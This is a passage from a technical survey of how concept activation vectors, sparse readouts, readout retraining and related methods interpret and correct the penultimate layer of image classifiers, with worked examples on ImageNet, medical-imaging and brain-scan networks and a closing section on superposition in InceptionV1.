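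Arithmetic guarantees some of this agreement. In ResNet50, only averaging separates the last block's output from h, so the whole path from that block to the logits is linear, and the proof above applies there too. Averaging the difference between two mean grids gives the difference between the two mean values of h, so with class means the products at the two layers are identical whenever the example images are the same. The same holds for InceptionV3. The values of 1.000 in the first row for ResNet50 are therefore not evidence about the network, and the SVM's values there are lower only because its vector varies. In InceptionV3 on CelebA, the SVM's agreement at this layer was 0.420.

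DenseNet121 has a normalisation step and a ReLU between its last dense layer and the averaging, so scores at that dense layer may not agree with those at the penultimate layer. On CelebA, agreement was 0.200, which means that the scores at the two layers differed by 0.8 on average and were close to opposite for most concepts. One possible reason is that each dense layer adds only a few channels to those passed on from earlier layers, so its own output is a small part of what h contains. Scores at the fifth layer back agreed perfectly with those at the penultimate layer, even though that layer is further away.

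In ResNet50 on ImageNet, agreement fell steadily to 0.244, and the SVM did better than class means at every layer after the first. Aslam and colleagues suggest that class means may be a poorer estimate when a task has many classes, and they recommend an SVM for such tasks. Their ImageNet test used only one concept, stripes, with several animal classes, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. A penultimate-layer score is probably a fair guide to the block just before it in some networks, but anyone interested in an earlier layer should measure it directly.

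### Detecting a concept and adding it

SVMs and class means disagree partly because an SVM estimates the direction that best detects a concept, while the difference between class means estimates how adding the concept changes the activations. Suppose that a layer has two units. Snow raises unit 1 by 1 and doesn't affect unit 2, so adding snow to a photograph moves the activations along (1, 0). Bright light raises both units by the same amount, which varies from photograph to photograph. This makes unit 1 alone a poor snow detector. Subtracting unit 2 cancels the effect of light, so the best detector is the direction (1, −1).

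If a class has readout weights of 0.5 and 1.0, adding snow raises its logit by 0.5. The dot product of the weights and the detector is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so a TCAV score based on the detector would be 0 when it should be 1.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call (1, 0) the concept's encoding direction and (1, −1) its decoding direction. They treat a layer's activations as a sum of encoding directions sᵢ, each multiplied by the amount αᵢ of its concept in the input:

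h = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + …

The decoding direction uᵢ recovers the amount of concept i from h, as αᵢ = uᵢ·h. A linear classifier trained to detect the concept approximates uᵢ, and the difference between class means estimates the encoding direction sᵢ. The concept's effect on logit k is Wₖ·sᵢ, so TCAV requires the encoding direction, but Kim and colleagues' procedure produces an approximate decoding direction.

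In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of estimating a concept's direction, the difference between class means and the weight vector of a linear SVM, by adding known concepts to images. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one class of a bone-age dataset. They found the true direction by comparing activations for the same image with and without the addition. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16, the difference between class means was closer to the true direction than the SVM's vector was, but the SVM was better at distinguishing images with the concept from those without it. Pahde and colleagues therefore advise that a linear classifier may be the better choice for deciding whether an image contains the concept.

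In another of their datasets, synthetic birds, a single body part defined each class, so TCAV scores for that part should be far from 0.5. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18, every method reached the maximum distance of 0.5, although the vectors did not localise the parts well. This may be another consequence of linearity. If only averaging and the readout follow that layer, the score is 0 or 1 for any direction, so even a vector unrelated to the part reaches the maximum distance.

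### When the examples contain more than the concept

Subtracting the class means cancels out light only if photographs with and without snow are equally bright on average. If the snowy photographs are brighter by 2, the difference between the means becomes (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (3, 2). The dot product of this difference with the readout weights is 3.5, seven times the effect of snow alone.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) calls a CAV entangled when it also separates images with and without a second concept. The TCAV score for the first concept then includes the effect of the second. A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the example images. If the stripes are always on the right, the vector may represent stripes on the right rather than stripes in general, though averaging over positions should weaken this effect in a ResNet's penultimate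 layer.

This objection applies to one of Aslam and colleagues' checks. They trained networks to tell blond hair from other hair colours in CelebA, where 99.35% of blond people wear no necktie. Class means gave neckties a score of 1.000 for the non-blond class at every layer tested in all three image networks, whereas the SVM's score dropped to 0.452 at one layer of DenseNet121. Aslam and colleagues took this as evidence that class means find the right direction. But most people who wear neckties are men, so the difference between the two means also includes short hair and other features that are more common in men. A network that ignored neckties could give the same score. Comparing men with and without neckties would be a fairer test.

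Nicolson and colleagues re-examined an earlier use of CAVs in skin-cancer diagnosis and found that entangled concepts made the scores uninterpretable. They also found that the choice of comparison images could substantially change what a vector meant. Aslam and colleagues compared lesions with regular streaks and lesions with irregular streaks against the same pool of lesions without annotated streaks. Both vectors therefore contain whatever distinguishes lesions with streaks from that pool. If the melanoma logit's products were 0.3 for regular and 0.5 for irregular streaks, both would score 1, and a reader couldn't tell whether the irregularity mattered. Kim and colleagues suggest training a relative CAV in such cases, which here would separate irregular from regular streaks directly. With class means, the relative CAV is the irregular-streak vector minus the regular-streak vector, so its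 product is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

Someone can also deliberately alter the example images to produce a misleading result. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that small changes to these images can make an irrelevant concept look important or hide a relevant one, without changing the network. Anyone who relies on a CAV as evidence therefore needs to know where its example images came from.

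### Changing the concept in the image

The most direct answer to confounding is to change the concept and leave everything else alone. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect of a concept C on a classifier's output f as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is the image, E is an average over images, and do(C = 1) means adding the concept to the image rather than selecting images that already have it.

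They first used images of a single bar, where the class was the bar's orientation and the concept was its colour. They could recolour each bar and see exactly how the output changed. They also trained classifiers to tell women from men in CelebA, with blond hair as the concept, and used a generative network to change the hair colour.

| Training images with the concept | Causal concept effect | TCAV score |
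|---|---|---|
| Red bars: 60% of horizontal, 40% of vertical | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Red bars: 99% of horizontal, 1% of vertical | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Blond hair: 60% of women, 40% of men | 0.05 (approximate) | 0.76 |
| Blond hair: 99% of women, 1% of men | 0.52 (approximate) | 1.00 |

In the first row, recolouring the bars had no effect on the output, yet the TCAV score was well above neutral. However, CaCE is a change in probability, where 0 is neutral, while TCAV is a share of images, where 0.5 is neutral. For blond hair in the third row, a tiny effect that is positive for three-quarters of the images would be consistent with both values. The table is still a good reason not to read a TCAV score as a measure of importance.

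At the penultimate layer, the two approaches are closely related. For a logit, the effect of changing the concept is

E[zₖ | do(C = 1)] − E[zₖ | do(C = 0)] = Wₖ · (E[h | do(C = 1)] − E[h | do(C = 0)])

The expression in brackets is a difference between class means, like the one that Aslam and colleagues use, except that it comes from edited versions of the same images instead of two separate collections. A researcher who can edit the images can therefore keep the simple product and avoid the confounding. (Goyal and colleagues measured probabilities, which are not linear in h, so their figures are not such products.)

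The edits are difficult to make. Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images, to produce pairs differing only in the concept. For the bars, newly generated pairs gave estimates of 0.02 and 0.59, against true effects of 0.00 and 0.58. When they instead used the autoencoder to flip the colour in existing images, the second estimate was only 0.30. They caution that the generator can learn the same correlations as the classifier and, for example, add cars whenever it adds a bicycle.

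Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, object that measuring the causal concept effect requires highly controllable data or very accurate generators. They ask whether a concept is necessary for a class (every input that gets the class label has the concept) or sufficient for it (every input with the concept gets the label). To detect the concept, they copy the part of the network after the chosen layer and retrain it on concept labels. At the penultimate layer, that part is a single linear map, so their detector is a linear probe. Their approach needs no edited images, but it defines relations between sets of inputs, so if every doctor in the data wears a lab coat, the coat counts as necessary even if the network ignores it.

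### Concepts that no single direction captures

A CAV also assumes that one direction separates examples with the concept from examples without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out in *Concept Activation Regions* that training encourages the penultimate layer to separate classes linearly, but not concepts. For example, a layer with two units could place tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). If each class's readout weights equal its position, the network classifies all four perfectly. But the two striped animals are at opposite corners, as are the two without stripes, so no straight line separates the pairs. Both pairs also have a mean of (0, 0), so the difference between their means is zero and gives no concept direction. This couldn't happen in a fully collapsed layer with enough units, where a linear probe can separate any group of classes from the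 rest.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region found by a nonlinear classifier. Their score for a class, TCAR, is the share of its examples that fall inside the region. At the penultimate layer, they correlated this score with the share of each class's examples that human annotators had marked as having the concept. The correlation was 1.00 for handwritten digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. However, TCAR doesn't use the readout weights. It measures how often a concept is present in a class, so an accurate concept detector should do well on this test, while TCAV is meant to measure whether the concept affects the output.

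Crabbé and van der Schaar also examined a network that predicts death from prostate cancer, using records of 171,942 men. Classifiers on its penultimate layer identified the disease's five grades with 90% to 100% accuracy, and the network associated higher grades with death. They conclude that the network had discovered the grading system doctors use. But doctors derive the grade from two scores that are among the network's inputs, so the layer might only have preserved those scores. Running the same test on an untrained copy of the network would help distinguish these explanations.

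d'Aquin (2023), in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, drops the boundary altogether and looks at how a concept's examples are spread over the whole layer. A self-organising map is a grid of cells, here 15 × 15, each with its own vector. Training moves these vectors so that similar activations land in the same cell or in neighbouring ones. d'Aquin trains a map on a layer's activations for the full dataset and records the share Q of inputs that land in each cell. He then does the same for the examples of one concept, which gives P, and computes the relative entropy:

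D = Σ P ln(P/Q)

The sum runs over the cells. D is 0 if the concept's examples are distributed across the cells in the same way as the other examples, and it grows as they concentrate in cells where other examples are rare.

One of d'Aquin's networks predicted from painters' biographies, with 72.6% accuracy, whether a major museum held their work. Relative entropy for the two output classes rose from the first layer to the penultimate one, as expected. Painters from Florence stood out more in the penultimate layer, while painters from Antwerp and New York City stood out in the first, perhaps because their biographies use distinctive words. Another network, a ResNet18 with an extra layer, estimated people's ages from photographs with an average error of 6.44 years. Ethnic groups had higher relative entropy than genders on average. D'Aquin suggests that ethnicity matters more than gender in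 the network, though he warns that the groups may differ in age.

The size of a group also affects this comparison. A group that makes up a share p of the dataset can't have a relative entropy above ln(1/p), because no cell can contain more of the group's examples than it has inputs. The limit is 0.69 for half of the dataset and 2.3 for a tenth, so smaller groups can score higher. Very small groups score highly even when chosen at random. If inputs were spread evenly over the 225 cells, any 21 painters would score at least ln(225/21), or about 2.4, because they can occupy at most 21 cells. d'Aquin ranked artistic movements with little more than 20 painters alongside larger ones. Random groups of the same size would provide a baseline. In the age network, random groups with the same ages would also show how much of an ethnic group's score is due to age alone.

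## ImageNet and medical classifiers that rely on backgrounds and artefacts

A classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them relies on a shortcut, a feature that often accompanies the class in the training data but is not part of it. Researchers call such features spurious, and they call features that belong to the object core features. To test for a shortcut with a concept activation vector, someone must first suspect it and collect examples. Another way to find shortcuts is to inspect the readout weights, because every shortcut has to pass through them. But a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has about two million of these weights (2,048 units times 1,000 classes), far too many for a person to inspect.

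### Readouts with few units per class

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the network unchanged up to its penultimate layer and fitted a new readout in which most weights are zero. They used the elastic net, a standard method for sparse linear models. In its simplest form, where the output is a single number y, it chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

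(1/2N) Σ (w·h + b − y)² + λ[α‖w‖₁ + ½(1 − α)‖w‖²]

The first term is the error over N examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalties in brackets. ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty grows at the same rate however small a weight is, so a unit gets a nonzero weight only if that reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. The squared penalty tends to spread weight across units that vary together. For classifiers, a classification loss replaces the squared error. Wong and colleagues fitted readouts at many values of λ and kept the sparsest one whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best.

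On ImageNet, the sparse readout used only 20 to 30 units per class, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. In a network that classifies ten kinds of scene, accuracy fell more, from 83.3% to 77.4%. The table shows how well each ImageNet readout works with only some of its units.

| ImageNet accuracy | All units | Only the 10 largest weights per class | All but those 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original readout | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
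| Sparse readout | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

A class's ten largest weights therefore describe the sparse readout fairly well but the original readout poorly. In a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, using only the original readout's five largest weights gave 53.1% accuracy, close to guessing, while using only the other weights gave 91.3%.

Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could predict what the ImageNet network would do. Online workers saw pictures of what activated five of the units used for a class, along with the units' weights, but not the name of the class. They then picked which of three photographs they thought the network would give the highest probability for that class. Over 1,000 tasks, they were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse readout and 35.6% with the original; guessing would give 33.3%. The original had little chance of doing well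 in this test, because five units are only 0.2% of what it uses for a class, but up to a quarter of what the sparse readout uses. The comparison is still realistic, because nobody could look through all 2,048 units.

Using sparse readouts, Wong and colleagues also found a shortcut in Debiased-BERT, a model for detecting toxic comments. The model treated mentions of religions, nationalities and other identity groups as evidence against toxicity, after its developers had trained it not to treat them as signs of toxicity. Wong and colleagues confirmed this by adding "christianity" to toxic comments. In three examples, the toxicity score fell from 0.51 or 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.49, below the threshold of 0.5. These comments were already close to the threshold, so the examples are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its importance.

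A sparse readout is a new classifier, so findings about it may not hold for the original. For example, if two units respond to snow, the elastic net may drop one that the original readout weighted heavily.

### Core and spurious units

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) kept the original readout and had people inspect only the five units that contributed most to each class. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small image changes designed to cause errors, because units in such robust networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. For each class, they ranked units by their average contribution over the training images that the network assigned to that class. Because this ranking considers one logit at a time, a highly ranked unit may favour a rival class even more, like the fur unit in the wolf and husky example.

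Online workers reviewed 1,160 pairings of a unit with a class, five for each of 232 classes. For each pairing, they saw the five images of the class that activated the unit most, heat maps of where the unit was active, and versions of the images altered to activate it more. Five workers judged each pairing, and a majority decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. They marked 160 pairings as spurious. These affected 93 classes, and all five units were spurious for space bars, miniskirts and seat belts.

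To test how much ordinary networks rely on the same features, Singla and Feizi added noise to the image regions where the units were active. If m is the unit's activation map, scaled from 0 to 1, and z is random noise, an image x becomes

x + σ(z ⊙ m)

where ⊙ multiplies position by position and σ sets the strength. A standard ResNet-50 recognised drakes with 95.4% accuracy. Noise in any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise in any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

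Drakes were an extreme case. Averaged over classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in core regions as from noise in spurious ones. Larger regions receive more noise, which could distort such comparisons, but Singla and Feizi found similar trends for individual features when they equalised the amount of noise. But the noise leaves the water visible, so the test measures how sensitive a network is to damage in a region, not what it would do without the water.

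### Shortcuts in part of a class

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) asked the stricter question of whether a spurious feature alone can trigger a class when no object of that class is in the picture. They call such features harmful. They also argue that ranking units by average contribution misses shortcuts that appear in only some of a class's images.

Suppose a bird feeder adds 2 to the hummingbird logit but appears in only 15% of hummingbird photographs. Its average contribution is 0.3, so it ranks below a unit that adds 0.5 to the logit for every photograph if they are ranked by average contribution. But the feeder's contribution has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85 × 2² = 0.51 across photographs, compared with zero for the unit. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore looked for the directions in which contributions vary most within a class.

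For class k, let ψ be the list of all units' contributions to the logit, and ψ̄ its average over the class's training images. A principal component analysis of ψ gives perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, in order of how much ψ varies along them. The contribution of component l to the logit is

αₗ = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (ψ − ψ̄)·vₗ

and the logit is a constant plus the sum of all the αₗ. If a feeder raises the contributions of two units by 0.8 and 0.6, and a component points in the direction (0.8, 0.6), then the second factor is 1 and the first is 1.4. The component adds 1.4 to the logit, which is the two units' combined increase.

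For each ImageNet class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variance in a robust ResNet-50. They generated a picture that maximised each component, starting from a plain grey image. They inspected the ten components whose pictures the network assigned to the class with the most confidence. This took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components remained, in 233 classes. They included bird feeders for hummingbirds, graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas. When they applied their method to a robust network from the Salient ImageNet work, they found the bird feeder, which was missing from the five units with the highest average contributions.

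The most convincing evidence comes from real photographs that show a spurious feature without the object. Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 of these for each of 100 components. They then measured AUC, the chance that a network assigns a higher class probability to a true image of the class than to one of these photographs. The robust ResNet-50 had a mean AUC of 0.630, so it ranked the photograph without the object higher 37% of the time. This score could be too low, because the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four networks misclassified, and this ResNet-50 was one of the four. But the robust network from the Salient ImageNet work, which was not among the four, scored 0.651. More accurate networks did better, with a mean of 0.803 for the large ConvNeXt-L and 0.910 for a version first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset in which bird feeders have their own class.

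Because the αₗ add up to the logit, SpuFix can correct a shortcut by subtracting the spurious component's contribution whenever it is positive. This raised the robust network's mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the lost accuracy had come from the shortcuts, as in cropped test images labelled "puck" in which no puck is visible. Neuhaus and colleagues also transferred the correction to other networks by finding the direction in each that best matched the component. The gains in mean AUC were smaller in these networks. One of the larger gains was in the transformer VOLO-D5, from 0.882 to 0.907, while its accuracy stayed at 87.1%. SpuFix removes only the contribution above the class average, so the spurious feature's average contribution remains in every image's logit as part of the constant.

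### Retraining only the readout

SpuFix requires someone to identify the spurious components. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tried a simpler correction in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They kept the penultimate layer fixed and trained new readout weights on a small set of images in which the shortcut does not predict the label. They reasoned that a network may already represent the core feature well but give it too little weight.

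Suppose one unit is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and another is +1 for water backgrounds and −1 for land backgrounds. If the readout gives them weights of 1 and 2, a waterbird on water scores 3, but a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. The network misclassifies every bird on the unusual background, even though the first unit identifies every bird correctly. Setting the second weight to 0 corrects all of these errors.

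Kirichenko and colleagues looked for this situation in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the standard version, only 240 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. They trained ResNet-50 networks, already pretrained on ImageNet, on several versions of the dataset and measured each network's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately.

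| Training images | Worst accuracy, normal test images | Worst accuracy, birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on the usual background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on the usual background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| All on plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With the background removed, even the network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background did almost as well as one trained only on birds against grey, so it still had good bird features. The network trained on plain grey (last row) can't have learned to associate birds with backgrounds, yet it did little better on normal images than the 95% network (second row). Part of the 95% network's error rate may therefore come from unfamiliar or distracting backgrounds instead of a learned shortcut, but this can't explain the 38.4% in the third row.

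Pretraining on ImageNet, which has many bird classes, may also have supplied the bird features, so a second experiment used no pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top (the shortcut) and a harder picture below (the core feature). When the two always agreed in training, ResNet-20 networks relied on the top digit alone and got 0% accuracy on the worst combination. But a linear classifier trained on the same frozen features, using balanced data, could still accurately distinguish 7s from 9s and coats from dresses in the lower pictures. It was much less accurate for cars and trucks, unless 1% or 5% of the networks' training images broke the pattern.

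Such a classifier is a linear probe for the correct label, and retraining the readout makes the probe's prediction the network's output. On standard benchmarks, retraining the readout matched or beat the best existing methods for raising accuracy on the group the network classifies least accurately. Kirichenko and colleagues report that retraining on held-out images works considerably better than retraining on the original training images. Hill and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks were about equally far from neural collapse on both kinds of data. This counts against the explanation that collapse removes the variation among training images that distinguishes core from spurious features.

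The method can't restore a feature that the layer has lost, as the cars and trucks show. It also needs balanced data, and collecting it usually requires knowing what the shortcut is. The background information stays in the layer after retraining, so a probe for water would still succeed even if the new readout ignored the background.

### Artefacts in medical images

A shortcut in a medical image may be something a doctor or machine left there. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays. Pahde and colleagues, in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, studied such artefacts in skin photographs, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and heart recordings. Some were already in the data. For example, rulers often appear beside malignant skin lesions and plasters beside benign ones, and pacemakers are more common in X-rays of enlarged hearts.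 The researchers added other artefacts to one class per dataset, including a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, a timestamp and extra brightness.

They compared single units with concept activation vectors as artefact detectors. For each artefact, they chose the best unit on validation images and trained a linear support vector machine to find the concept activation vector. They then ranked test images by the unit and by the vector. The table gives average precision, which is 1 if every image with the artefact ranks above every image without it.

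| Artefact | ResNet-50, direction | ResNet-50, best unit | Transformer, direction | Transformer, best unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Ruler | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Microscope circle | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Timestamp | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Pacemaker | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Brightness | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

These figures come from the ResNet's last block and the transformer's last layer. (For the ResNet, Pahde and colleagues took each channel's maximum over the image, whereas the readout uses its average, so their vector is not quite the penultimate layer.) Directions did better than single units in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception, pacemakers in the ResNet, must reflect a poorly fitted direction, because a direction can put all its weight on one unit, so the best direction is at least as good as the best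 unit. Single units did especially badly in the transformer, as one would expect if its axes are not privileged.

Sparse autoencoders might do better than either when several concepts share units. Pahde and colleagues suggested using them to separate artefacts from medically valid features but did not test this.

They also used the directions to correct the networks. One method fine-tunes the network with a penalty on how much its output changes along the artefact's direction. Another removes that direction from the activations without further training, either for every image or only for images that meet a condition, such as appearing to contain the artefact. The table shows ResNet-50 accuracy on clean test images, then on test images that all contain the artefact.

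| Correction | Microscope circle | Timestamp | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% / 28% | 97% / 62% | 81% / 44% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty | 86% / 76% | 97% / 96% | 82% / 79% |
| Removal from every image | 82% / 59% | 83% / 92% | 72% / 76% |
| Removal under a condition | 87% / 60% | 97% / 92% | 81% / 76% |

Removing a direction from every image can damage valid features that overlap with it. In a VGG-16 skin lesion classifier, this cut accuracy on clean images from 85% to 42%, while conditional removal left accuracy at 84%.

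Fine-tuning reduced the transformer's measured sensitivity to all three artefact directions to zero, but accuracy on images with the artefact barely changed. It went from 27% to 31% for the circle, stayed at 42% for the timestamp and went from 25% to 31% for brightness. Either the artefacts also shifted the activations in other directions, or sensitivity to a tiny step along the direction poorly predicted the effect of a whole artefact. Adding the artefact to test images and counting errors is therefore a more reliable way to check a correction than measuring sensitivity.

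### Separating concepts that occur together

Patients' characteristics are harder to test this way, because nobody can add a different sex or age to a brain scan. They are also correlated with each other, so a probe may find one concept only because the network represents another. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, divide the variance of a layer's activations among many concepts at once:

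1. Standardise every unit and every concept, and add the outcome that the network predicts to the list of concepts.
2. Find the weighted combination of units and the weighted combination of concepts that have the highest covariance. Subtract what each explains from its own set and repeat, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance between units and concepts.
3. Within each pair, put the concepts in order of squared weight. Use them in that order to predict the combination of units, and credit each concept only with the variance it explains beyond those before it.
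4. Convert these credits into shares of the layer's total variance and add them up over all pairs.

The share of concept c is Σᵢ ‖γᵢ‖² ΔSSᵢ,c / Var(H), where ΔSSᵢ,c is the variance that c adds in pair i, γᵢ measures how strongly each unit follows that pair's combination, and Var(H) is the layer's total variance. Variance that no concept explains forms a separate share, so the shares add up to 1.

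Suppose a network's output depends only on sex, and sex has a correlation of 0.23 with binge drinking. Binge drinking alone would explain 0.23², or about 5%, of the output's variance, and a probe could detect binge drinking. In step 3, sex comes first and explains all the variance, so none is left for binge drinking to explain. This ordering is a convention. If a network also used a weak but genuine sign of drinking that was correlated with sex, the variance explained by both would still be attributed to sex.

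Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated images where they knew each concept's true share of the importance. At the penultimate layer, ICON assigned about 22% of the importance to the wrong concepts, against 39% for the best alternative. They also examined a skin-lesion network trained on images without the microscope circle. As they added the circle to more of the melanoma images used for the audit, a linear probe's score for it reached 12% of the total over all concepts and classes, because recognising melanoma helps to predict the circle. ICON's score for the circle stayed below 1% in the last two layers.

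Some of the penultimate layer's variance lies in dimensions that don't affect the output, so a concept's share of that variance doesn't measure how much it contributes to the decision. Rane and colleagues therefore follow each concept through several layers up to the output.

One network used brain scans from about 6,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to distinguish people who said they binge drank at least weekly from people who said they never did. It was 60.0% accurate, against 50% for guessing. Sex explained more of its output than any other concept did, and binge drinking itself explained essentially nothing further. To check this, the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. Most of the network's apparent skill therefore depended on sex. With about 1,200 test participants,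 53.3% is a little over two standard errors above chance, so a faint signal from drinking, or from another correlated concept, may remain.

A second network estimated people's ages from their scans with an average error of 2.89 years. Scanner settings, such as the position of the table, explained a noticeable share of the variance in the early layers but almost none at the output, where age explained about 77%. Employment status had the highest linear probe score after age, which is unsurprising because older people are more often retired. Rane and colleagues tested whether the predictions depended on each of eight highly ranked concepts once age and the other seven were known. Employment status did not pass, and only three concepts did: the date of the scan, reaction time and how often the person drank alcohol. These were ICON's top three after age, but each explained less than half a percent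 of the variance.

Researchers who use such networks care most about the brain-age gap, the difference between predicted and actual age, which they hope reflects disease. Age leaves about 23% of the variance in the predictions unexplained, and nearly all of this comes from the gap. The 30 concepts that Rane and colleagues tested explained less than one of those 23 percentage points. Scanner settings and social background are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap, at least through linear effects, but ICON can't show whether the rest reflects disease, an untested shortcut or error.

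## The last layer of InceptionV1 and the dispute over tangled neurons

Units in ordinary networks can be much harder to interpret than those in the robust network that Singla and Feizi inspected. For years the standard example was the last layer of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped make it the standard example reported that nearly every unit in that layer becomes interpretable after ordinary changes to the architecture. Other researchers dispute how significant this finding is.

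InceptionV1 has nine blocks of convolutions, numbered 3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b. The last block produces 1,024 channels. The network averages each channel over the image and passes the averages to a linear readout. As in a ResNet, the channels of the last block therefore correspond one to one with the units of the penultimate layer.

### A unit for cats and cars

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues proposed to explain networks one unit and one connection at a time, with InceptionV1 as their main subject. The early layers suited this approach. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorts their 1,056 units into groups and notes that they are easier to study because only a few steps separate them from the image. The late layers seemed disordered. Researchers at the time thought that people could make sense of only about 5% of the units in the last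 layer, according to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report.

The most famous polysemantic unit, 4e:55, responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether the two might share some feature and decided they did not, because images synthesised to activate the unit contained whiskers, fur and shiny car fronts. The unit is in block 4e, two blocks before the last, so it is not in the penultimate layer.

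*Zoom In* also described a car detector whose signal seemed to spread over several units in the next layer that mainly responded to dogs. Olah and colleagues took this to mean that the network was representing cars with units it mostly used for something else, which they called superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition*, the 2022 work in which Elhage and colleagues found five features arranged as a pentagon, shows how such sharing can pay. Their simplest networks squeeze a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then try to restore the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Suppose there are three features, each either 0 or 1, and h has only two units. The network can give the features three directions that are 120° apart:

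| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Snow | 0 | −1 |

A photograph with only a cat gives h = (0.87, 0.5). To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction. The result is 1 for cat and −0.5 for both car and snow. The ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so with b = 0 the network restores all three features exactly. It also does this for a car alone or snow alone. But if a cat and a car appear together, h is (0, 1), and the network reads back 0.5 for each of them instead of 1. If all three appear, their directions cancel, so h is (0, 0) and the network reads back 0 for every feature.

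Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often this happens. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, the expected squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give cat and car a unit each and always guess p for snow, which has an expected error of p(1 − p). When each feature is present 10% of the time, sharing gives an error of 0.017 and the alternative gives 0.09. At 50%, sharing gives 0.56 and the alternative gives 0.25. Sharing has the lower error when p is below 1/3.

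Unit 2 in this example is a cat-and-car unit, with an activation of 0.5 for either, although nothing connects cats with cars here. Rotating all three directions by 120° would make it a car-and-snow or a cat-and-snow unit, and the network would work equally well. If real units are like this, a researcher learns little from their top images and has to find the underlying directions first, usually with a sparse autoencoder. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model.

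The toy model shows that superposition can be a good solution, but not that InceptionV1 uses it. Each of InceptionV1's units has a ReLU, but the two units in the example don't, so those two are no more privileged than any other pair of axes. InceptionV1's last layer also has 1,024 units for 1,000 classes, so each class could have its own unit. The layer would have too few units only if the network also represented many finer features there.

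### The retrained network

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now rejects superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's tangled neurons. He works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. He argues that problems with the architecture made the later layers "overflow", and that weak tools made them look even less coherent than they were.

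Since 2014, researchers have changed network architectures to help deep layers learn. Cammarata reports that with such improvements, 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer are easily interpretable, even though the model's size and training data are unchanged. He and his colleagues had previously found almost none that were. Leiphone cites ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, as a modern architecture with a last layer this interpretable.

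Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. The smaller versions had a single unit for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate units for specific cars.

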